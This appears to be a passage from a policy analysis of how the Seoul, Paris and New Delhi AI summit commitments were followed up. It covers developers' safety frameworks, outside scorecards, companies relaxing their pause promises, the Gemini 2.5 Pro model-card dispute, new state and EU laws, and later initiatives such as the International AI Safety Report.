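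The Seoul commitments don't say who should check whether developers kept them. Outcome 2 makes developers "accountable" for safety, but the one undertaking under it covers only arrangements inside the company. Undertaking VII mentions sharing more detail with "trusted actors", including a company's home government, where appropriate. Undertaking VIII asks developers to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all", so a company that consults nobody could comply by saying so. The text mentions the summit in France only as a deadline. The developers did not promise to present anything there, and the British and South Korean governments, which announced the commitments, did not promise that anyone would check.

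Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, bringing the total to 20. On a literal reading of the text, the newcomers had to publish a framework by the Paris summit, which opened three days later.

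### The November 2024 conference

The only organised checkpoint between the Seoul and Paris summits was a conference in the San Francisco Bay Area on 21 and 22 November 2024. The UK's AI Safety Institute ran it with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and billed it as a "Road to France" event. The call for papers is online as *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), under the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute.

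The call invited signatories to present "their current or draft safety frameworks (or parts thereof)" for feedback. It went through the commitments almost number by number, but its questions were about how to carry them out well, such as who should set thresholds and why, which information should go only to governments, and what would help a company that had not yet written a framework. None of the questions addressed whether a particular company was on course to publish its framework in time.

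Most of what is public about the guest list comes from freedom-of-information requests. In its first reply, *Response* (2024), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the event was mainly for employees of signatory companies working on the commitments, and also for researchers in related fields. It withheld the names of individuals as personal data. When the same person asked again, the department named 44 organisations. They included model evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, the EU's AI Office, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the AI Now Institute, a prominent critic of the industry.

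The department introduced these organisations as "signatories to the commitments", which must be a mistake, because they are the outside guests and none of the companies that signed at Seoul is among them. The list also records invitations rather than attendance, and it does not show which developers took part.

About 100 people from signatory companies, universities and civil society attended, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). They heard presentations on 51 accepted papers and reached "several areas of consensus", which the report does not list. The organisers had planned to publish lightly edited proceedings with most of the submissions. They do not seem to have done so, though some authors may have posted their papers separately.

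*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, a GovAI post written the following January by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, called the conference an "additional checkpoint" at which companies had shared detailed updates on their frameworks. The conference may well have done some good, because a company that had to appear before METR and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in November had a reason to have a draft ready by then, and still had almost three months to improve it. The UK government had promoted the event by saying it would show companies where and how to strengthen their safety plans.

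But developers could choose which parts of a framework to show, or show nothing, and the public never learned what each developer had done. The deadline had not yet passed either, so no developer could have missed it. GovAI, which hosted the companies, also gave some of them feedback on their frameworks. That is a sensible role for a research organisation that wants better frameworks, but it made the conference more about improving frameworks than checking compliance.

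### Paris, where the deadline fell

Dennis and colleagues wanted the Paris summit to check whether developers had kept their commitments. They asked for progress updates on the safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of AI safety institutes, and proposed making the summits "the definitive global forum for tracking progress" on the developers' commitments. Companies would brief the other participants on their frameworks at each summit, which would expose them to regular public scrutiny. But with a new administration arriving in Washington, they thought securing the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them.

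Their request for more Chinese signatories was partly met. They had named Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance as examples, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined just before the summit. The briefings were not part of the official programme, according to people who followed the summit closely. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote that the programme "excluded follow-up from companies" that had promised frameworks in time for Paris. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also writing for RUSI, said participating organisations had to arrange presentations on the frameworks themselves, "hastily" and in hotels away from the summit venue.

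The two accounts are consistent. Campos and Touzet also saw progress at side events in research on managing AI risks. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the AI analyst Wildeford (2025) wrote that creating and improving voluntary commitments had been a key theme of the first two summits but "wasn't present at all in Paris".

All of these writers wanted the summit to stay focused on safety and were disappointed, so their claims are weaker evidence than the official programme or an organiser's account would be. The exclusion may not have been total. Three weeks before the summit, Dennis and colleagues expected safety work to remain a core part of the "trust in AI" track, one of five. Google DeepMind and Meta took part in a session on thresholds that the OECD and the British institute organised during the summit, although it covered how to set thresholds, not whether companies had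 met their deadline. The governance map that the Franco-Indian working group drew up beforehand also covered safety frameworks, so the French side knew about them.

If the trust track did include a session for the companies, Campos and Touzet were wrong about the programme, but Ó hÉigeartaigh could still be right that the main presentations took place elsewhere. Either way, the Paris statement only noted the commitments and included no findings.

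The hosts of the Paris summit could have reported some good news by listing which companies had published a framework. Wildeford applauded new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI ahead of the summit, and took them as proof that summits could push companies to act. But the deadline set at Seoul did more to prompt these frameworks than anything that happened in Paris.

A public check of the commitments in Paris would also have been awkward for the hosts, because Mistral, often called France's national champion in AI, had signed at Seoul but published no framework by the summit. Wildeford complained that nobody seemed to care, and argued that voluntary commitments work only if people are willing to shame companies into keeping them. There is no evidence that Mistral's record influenced the programme, and the hosts' wish to talk about investment and opportunity is enough to explain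 the lack of a public check.

Companies that missed the deadline for a safety framework could continue without one. Eight of the 20 signatories still had no framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

### New promises in New Delhi

On 19 February 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he spoke for under four minutes, then called company leaders to the stage to join Prime Minister Narendra Modi. He introduced two commitments but numbered four points, the third and fourth of which repeated parts of the second.

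IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) gives their titles and a fuller summary:

- "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage": companies will produce anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that governments can see the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
- "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations": companies will work with governments and local partners on datasets and benchmarks for languages and cultures that existing tests cover poorly. Each company remains free to choose its own tools and methods.

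Neither pledge renews a promise made at Seoul, although both summits used the word "evaluations". At Seoul it meant tests of whether a model could cause severe harm, whereas at New Delhi it meant tests of whether a model works well for, say, a farmer who speaks a language with little written text online. Such tests could still help with safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language. But IANS and Vaishnaw described the pledge as being about how effective the systems are.

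Fortune nonetheless headed its account "A pair of safety commitments". In it, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, said that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

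The fullest list of signatories is in *The Big Picture* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group. The list has 11 companies, seven of which had signed at Seoul.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Seoul and New Delhi | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Seoul only | 01.ai, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |
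| New Delhi only | BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI, Soket |

Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* gives the same list without Amazon and Cohere. Vaishnaw called 12 people to the stage, but the longer list has only 11 companies, so either that list is missing a signatory or one company sent two people.

The New Delhi commitments do not appear to refer to Seoul, as TIME's report indicated. Neither Vaishnaw's speech nor IANS's detailed summary mentioned Seoul or safety frameworks. The text of the commitments would settle the matter, but any reference that the minister and several news organisations all passed over would have been very slight.

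The omission is odder than it was in Paris, because seven of the companies on stage had made both the Seoul commitments and the new ones. Asking about the Seoul commitments would not have embarrassed them, at least on publication, since all seven had published a safety framework, according to Wildeford's post and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Vaishnaw could have briefly said so, but that would have reminded everyone that other signatories had not published one.

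The New Delhi commitments are easier to follow up than those from Seoul in one respect. The Asia Group reports that companies are expected to describe their progress through established channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, in which developers answer standard questions about how they manage AI risks. The Seoul developers named no such channel. But the framework belongs to the G7 process, not the AI summits, and nobody has said that the Geneva summit will check whether companies have published the usage data due by then.

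Developers have meanwhile made safety commitments outside the summits. In September 2026, six Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House after meeting President Trump (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The four-point plan centres on internal controls and independent audits. At Seoul, the same companies had agreed only to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate".

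## Who checked the developers instead, and what did they find?

Outside groups did the checking that the summits did not. Two nonprofits counted and graded the developers' safety frameworks, a campaigning institute rated the leading companies more broadly, and a group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word. The easiest test was whether a company had published a framework at all. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, and the count was still 12 a year later.

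### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline. It graded the 16 original signatories and judged that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, breaks down these results further, with six companies having met the commitments, four having partly met them and six having fallen short.

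Six companies got an F, and the highest letter grade was Anthropic's B-, so a company could count as fully compliant and still earn a mediocre grade. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It also named Meta, xAI and Mistral as companies that fell short of the full promise. Mistral had no framework, but Meta and xAI had both published one by then, so publication alone was not enough to pass.

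METR, which tests AI models and first proposed this kind of policy in 2023, keeps a plainer record of which companies have published one. In March 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies, with xAI's policy marked as a draft. In December, it listed the same twelve companies and the same gaps. A separate METR comparison that month recorded which policies set conditions for halting a model's development or deployment. The table combines the list and the comparison.

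| Position in December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting only one of them | Amazon, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Framework with neither | Cohere |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
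| No framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

Only six of the 20 developers had written down both parts of the Seoul promise "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not contain.

The count has barely changed since. Williams and Freund still counted 12 companies, including Anthropic, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for GovAI made after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a policy by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

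METR is not a complete outsider, since it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and those companies have given it access to their models. These ties matter little for a list of published documents, which anyone can check. They would matter more if METR graded the documents. METR also warns readers not to take a listing as an endorsement.

### Why silence scores zero

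*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers the most careful model for scoring promises like these, though it covers a different set of pledges. It scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden administration had secured from them, most in 2023. Ten of the 16 also signed at Seoul.

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Three of the indicators, for example, concern the security of model weights, the learned numbers in a trained model that a thief could use to run a copy. They cover cybersecurity, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the researchers found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024 to show it had done as promised, and 0 otherwise. The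 researchers did not use leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

The companies averaged 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. On model-weight security, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

The 17% figure measures how much companies have disclosed about their security, and is only weak evidence of how secure they are. A company that protects its model weights very well but publishes nothing about it would score 0 out of 3, while one with mediocre defences and a web page describing all three measures could score 3.

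Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a company could have kept seven of the eight commitments in private, since only one was a promise to report publicly. They defended giving a zero where there was no public evidence on the grounds that the companies had made their promises in public and said they supported transparency, and that each could raise its score by publishing more. Outsiders also can't tell secret compliance from no compliance. If scorers left undisclosed cases out of the average, a company could improve its result by hiding its failures.

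The rule is harshest on security, because too much detail would help a thief. Some of the 16 companies also do little model development, so the commitment on weights barely applies to them. Wang and colleagues recommended tailoring future commitments to each company's role and having each company report what it had done, perhaps six months after signing.

Scoring silence as failure is fairer for the Seoul commitments, because developers promised in them to be open about how they manage risk, so an unexplained silence can itself break that promise. But a scorer would still have to decide whether the commitments' exception for sensitive information covers a particular gap.

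### The 2026 grades

The latest grades for the leading companies come from the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Each expert decided which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul | Framework published |
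|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No | No |
| Mistral | F | F | Yes | No |

The overall grades are a poor guide to who kept the Seoul commitments. Only one of the 37 indicators covers them directly, and the others cover topics such as military contracts, whistleblowing and harm to users. Z.ai finished above xAI even though xAI has published a framework and Z.ai hasn't.

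The experts' comments on the frameworks are more useful. The experts found that few companies set numerical thresholds, and the Midas Project had made a similar complaint the year before. xAI did set some, for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but its framework doesn't tie a breach to any decision about release. It also says that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". One reviewer called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

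Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* cautioned that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. This is a reason to treat the grades as informed opinion. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. That complaint is reasonable for some of the other indicators, but it does not explain the missing framework, because Mistral could have published its reasons for judging a model safe to release.

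### Four companies and the promise to pause

The reviewers' most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier promises to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had covered both halves of the Seoul promise in December 2025. The evidence is much stronger for some companies than for others.

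Anthropic's change is the best documented. It had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that language. The company now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

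Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge but even a long laboratory trial did not settle whether they were dangerous. Governments had been slow to act. And some safeguards planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* repeats a blunter explanation from an Anthropic executive, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

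Williams and Freund criticized the change at first but later accepted it. They worried that it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely and gave other companies an excuse to follow. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on overall risk, though it still mostly evaluates itself.

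The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic broadened that footnote in version 2.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to October 2024, so the broader wording was in force when the Seoul deadline fell. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always flagged this possibility, but that readers could easily think the promise was binding. If he is right, Anthropic's framework never contained an unconditional version of its Seoul promise.

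OpenAI made a smaller change two months after the Paris summit. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It is fair to say that this weakened OpenAI's commitment, but the company still promises not to deploy a highly capable model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks.

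In its earlier framework, quoted by METR, Meta made an unusually direct promise that "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the April 2026 version lets Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. They could still withhold approval, but the decision to stop is now left to their judgement.

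The case against Google is the weakest. The reviewers wrote that Google had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. But under the April 2026 version, Google releases a model to the public only after an internal body has judged the remaining risk acceptable, so a check on deployment remains. Google's earlier commitments were also qualified. In the framework it published just before the Paris summit, Google warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

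### Did the Seoul text allow this?

The Seoul commitments probably allowed companies to change even their promise to withhold a dangerous model, so long as they explained the change. In the copy in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the clause that lets developers change their approaches adds, in brackets, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". On a literal reading that includes the promise, which is in paragraph IV. Only the three broad outcomes and the duty to explain each change stay fixed.

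The words in brackets make it hard to argue that an "approach" means only a method, such as a new test or a different threshold, and so doesn't include a promise to hold back a model. They also defeat the objection that nothing in the Seoul text lets a company relax because its rivals have. The text gives companies a right to change their approach, and a company uses that right when it writes such a condition into its framework and explains it publicly.

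Anthropic clearly met the duty to explain by publishing a long account of what it had changed and why. OpenAI announced its new clause and the conditions for using it. Someone would still have to check whether Google and Meta published reasons, because the institute's indicator for the Seoul commitments covers only whether a company signed and whether it published and implemented a framework.

This reading gives the public little to rely on, because a developer could withdraw its promise at any time just by saying so.

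### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was about whether Google had told the public how it tested the model. Google released the model for free on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that there was no model card, the usual safety summary, because the release was "experimental". Six days later, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025) reported that critics thought this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at Seoul. Google published a short model card about a month after the release.

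In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. It accused Google of a "troubling breach of trust" and relied on three Seoul promises, which were to test models before deployment (with outside evaluators as appropriate), to be open about the process, and to disclose how governments and other outsiders were involved, if at all. In an accompanying statement quoted by TIME, Lord Browne warned of a dangerous race if companies like Google treated such commitments as optional. The signatories wanted a firm timetable for future safety reports.

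Google denied the charge. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its commitments, including those from Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked the model (*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025). Google told TIME that its testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that it had given the UK institute access only after the model's public release (*60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*).

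Google's position on testing is stronger than the letter suggests. The Seoul commitments require developers to assess risks before deployment, but not to involve a government. The plan for state-led testing before release came from the British chair's summary at Bletchley, and the developers did not include it in their own commitments.

Google is weaker on openness. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a report, so a month's delay isn't plainly a breach, but anyone could use the model during that month. If the word "experimental" excused the delay, any company could put off its report by using the same word. The parliamentarians' best point is about disclosing outside involvement. Journalists asked Google in the spring whether a government had tested the model, and Google didn't give a clear answer until August. Google could reply that the text asks only for a general explanation of how outsiders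 are involved, which need not cover each model. On balance, Google fell short of what it had led people to expect, and arguably of the text as well.

Nobody was responsible for deciding whether Google had complied. In July, before the letter, an MP asked the British government for its assessment. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the AI Security Institute was discussing frameworks with the major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She welcomed Google's latest framework but did not say whether the company had complied. Yet the institute was part of her own department and must have known when Google had given it the model, a key fact that was published by a magazine and not by the government.

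### What has become law

Since then, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of the commitments into legal duties. Anthropic traces these laws to the developers' voluntary frameworks, as do Williams and Freund of GovAI. The table compares three Seoul promises with the provisions that the Future of Life Institute and METR quote.

| Seoul promise | State laws: SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | EU code of practice |
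|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk in a framework | Define measurable tiers of risk |
| Explain the safeguards | Describe how the developer applies them | Put appropriate safeguards in place throughout a model's life |
| Withhold a model if its risks stay too high | Describe how the developer reviews risks before deciding to deploy | Base "go/no-go decisions" on whether the risks are acceptable |

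The biggest change is that California law now requires a large developer to write, publish and "comply with" its own framework, so breaking it violates state law as well as potentially damaging the developer's reputation. The developer still chooses the thresholds and may revise them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This is similar to the Seoul clause on evolving approaches, with a deadline added.

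Under SB 53, California's attorney general can take developers to court, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, which *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls a first for a state law. Those auditors will be the first people with a legal duty to check a developer's framework, something the summits never did.

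The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, whose duties for these models began in August 2025. A voluntary code of practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office but do not have to publish them in full. Mistral may therefore have given the regulator a framework that the public has never seen, which would satisfy the code but not the promise it made at Seoul.

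Some developers now keep separate documents for regulators. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". This gives companies an incentive to put their more ambitious promises in the document they can rewrite freely rather than the one a court can enforce. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, five of them from 2026, and volunteers and nonprofits still have to compare each version with the next.

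## Which pledges were carried on although later declarations did not mention them?

The Paris endorsers left out ten of the twelve pledges from Bletchley and Seoul, and the New Delhi endorsers left out thirteen of the fifteen from the first three summits. Even so, a scientific report, a network of government institutes, a UN panel, a fund for public-interest AI and two observatories were all still going in 2026. Each had an organisation responsible for the work. Nobody was responsible for the Seoul ministers' plan on shared risk thresholds, and no proposal appeared.

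### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a single report on the state of the science. The report has since become a series.

| Edition | Published | Next summit | What that summit's declarations contain about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul | Ministers note its publication and resolve to work together on future reports |
| First full report | January 2025 | Paris | Nothing |
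| Second full report | February 2026 | New Delhi | Nothing |

The writers published two shorter updates between the two full reports. The second, published on 25 November 2025, dealt with technical safeguards and risk management. *Second key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, introduces it to Australian readers and names the country's representative on the advisory panel, so at least one Bletchley government was still promoting the work at home.

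Britain does most of the organising for the International AI Safety Report. The Office of the Chair said in a press release that the UK government had commissioned the report and that its secretariat is based in the UK AI Security Institute. In the second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine secretariat staff at the institute and five at Mila, the Quebec research institute to which the chair, Yoshua Bengio, belongs. The Crown holds the copyright. More than 30 people write the report and have full discretion over its content. The British government does not seem to have published what this work costs.

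Other governments contribute by nominating experts to the advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists every one of the original 28 Bletchley countries except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The list begins with "including", so it may be incomplete, but with the EU, the OECD and the UN it already has 32 entries, which fits the stated total of "over 30".

India's treatment of the report shows that a declaration can reveal little about its host's views. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister who announced the companies' commitments in New Delhi, signed one of the forewords to the 2026 edition. He traced the report to the Bletchley summit and drew attention to its coverage of model evaluations and "dangerous capability thresholds". In another foreword, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, named all three earlier summits and looked forward to seeing the report showcased at the fourth, where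 Bengio did present it. The declaration that came out the same month does not mention the report, Bletchley, evaluations or thresholds.

The Paris and New Delhi declarations include no figure for developers' progress, but Bengio and colleagues tracked some of it in their report. They recorded that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### Is the report secure?

No government seems to have promised money for the report beyond 2026. If the report stays on schedule, a third full edition would appear early in 2027, in good time for the Geneva summit. The series is fairly robust, having already outlasted a change of government in Britain and two declarations that did not mention it. But it depends heavily on the British government, which could seriously damage it by reassigning nine people who work on it.

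The Paris endorsers reaffirmed their commitment to a UN scientific panel. The New Delhi declaration did not mention the panel, but its work went ahead. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was due to open in Geneva. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who announced the red-lines campaign in 2025.

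The panel's seven subjects include AI science, security, the economy, human rights and child safety, so its report partly overlaps with the older one. The two teams also describe their central problem in nearly the same way, saying that evidence about AI risks arrives slowly and that governments may act too late if they wait for it.

Bengio and colleagues confined the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel and limit the overlap with it. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, all of which the first edition had covered. This division is sensible because a report on severe risks can go deeper than a survey of everything. A finance ministry looking for savings might still question helping to pay for two international reports with the same chair.

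### The network of safety institutes

Leaders at Seoul expressed an ambition to develop a network for AI safety science, and this too became a working body. The Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention it, but its members still meet. On 12 February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of a recent meeting, which also looked ahead to the New Delhi summit. By then the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its name no longer contains the word "safety", so anyone tracking the pledge by keyword could easily miss it.

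### The Paris observatories

The Paris statement described three initiatives that an outside organisation would run, and the New Delhi declaration mentions none of them. All three have continued, though some have produced much more than others.

Of these pledges, the observatory on AI and energy has produced the most visible results. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency (IEA), announced at the Paris summit that it would open on 10 April 2025, the agency reported the week of the summit. The IEA published a long report on energy and AI in April, but the observatory did not open until June. According to the IEA, it launched with interactive tools for exploring data centres' electricity use by region and 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, gathered through a public call.

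The IEA has kept working on the subject since. In its plan for the following year, it promised more detailed data and a survey of how energy companies use AI. In April 2026 it published new findings, summarised in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, and the agency expected data centres' consumption to double by 2030. Birol also said that the agency would soon launch a platform where governments and industry could discuss these issues regularly.

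The IEA's work on AI and energy did not depend on a mention in the New Delhi declaration, because another group of governments was waiting for its data. The agency was already holding discussions with Canada's G7 presidency, and G7 leaders had asked for a plan on AI and energy.

The network of observatories on work has progressed more slowly. The International Labour Organisation and the OECD run it, according to the OECD's *AI Work labs* (2026). One member is an international group of research labs that studies how AI is changing jobs, especially for employees who are not managers. According to the OECD, the labs' 2025 annual report covers how the group was formed, its objectives and its strategy. That is reasonable for a first year, but still well short of the Paris aim of helping governments anticipate how AI will affect workplaces and training.

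The French government does not appear to have published a report on how its summit's results were carried out. The nearest equivalent was a conference that its labour ministry held for the summit's anniversary. A programme that the French association Arborus (2026) put online, apparently for the same event, lists a talk by an International Labour Organisation official on the observatory network's first year. The trade union Force Ouvrière also spoke at the conference and appeared dissatisfied. Its press release, *Sommet mondial sur l’IA en France*, has a subtitle that translates as "action at last?"

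In *Building Momentum*, a post published the week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised to track progress on past and future commitments across the summit series and to establish "exactly where we stand on implementation". The nonprofit, which endorsed the Paris statement, will need to separate the documents more carefully than it did in that post, which credits the New Delhi declaration with an emphasis on usage data that came from the companies' separate commitments.

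### Current AI

The Public Interest AI platform that nine countries founded in Paris became Current AI, a nonprofit. It is by far the best funded of the Paris initiatives. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that France put in €100 million and was joined by the Ford and MacArthur foundations, Google DeepMind and the software company Salesforce. Commitments had passed $400 million by July 2026. The backers expect no financial return. Ayah Bdeir, the chief executive, wants to build an AI service that anyone can use for free, and compares it to the World Wide Web.

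Current AI has raised and spent money slowly. In July 2025, five months after its launch, Current AI (2025) was still advertising for its first chief executive and said it already had more than $400 million in backing. The public total hardly changed over the next year and remains about a sixth of the $2.5 billion the organisation wants to raise over five years. In July 2026 Stanciuc reported that it had only just started spending. Seventeen months is a long time to reach that point in AI, even though any new funder needs time to hire staff and choose projects.

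Current AI's first product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that it and its partners built from open-source components in only seven weeks. It runs on Apertus, a language model from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, an article from EPFL, one of the two universities, describes a system that does not present itself as a person or try to keep people talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have spent and can delete all their data with one click.

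The Paris founders promised to support "digital public goods", tools or datasets that anyone may use, and an open chatbot built for the public fits that description. They also promised technical assistance and help with training, computing power and audits. The MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI* set out a similarly wide programme at the launch, including funding for locally relevant datasets, open tools and public oversight of AI. Current AI has barely started on these wider promises, and no summit has asked it to account for its progress.

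### New Delhi's own platforms

There is much less to report about the two newer platforms, the Global AI Impact Commons and the Trusted AI Commons, which came from New Delhi. The governments' wording suggests that the Impact Commons was further along. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, they take note of an Impact Commons that already "provides a practical platform", but recognise only "the development of" the Trusted AI Commons. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* also described the Trusted AI Commons as still to come.

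Neither platform seems to have been in the news since. This is weak evidence of failure, because a small online library can operate for months without press coverage. But the declaration names no operator, budget or opening date for either platform, so it is hard to know whom to ask about their status.

### Owners, dates and citations

The table lists six pledges and initiatives that were carried on and, for comparison, two Seoul pledges that did less well. "Next declaration" means the government texts of the summit after the one where the pledge or initiative began.

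| Pledge or initiative | Who does the work | Due date | In the next declaration? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (Bletchley) | Bengio's team, commissioned by the UK | Before the Paris summit | Yes | Second full edition published |
| Network of safety institutes (Seoul) | Government institutes | None | No | Meeting under a new name |
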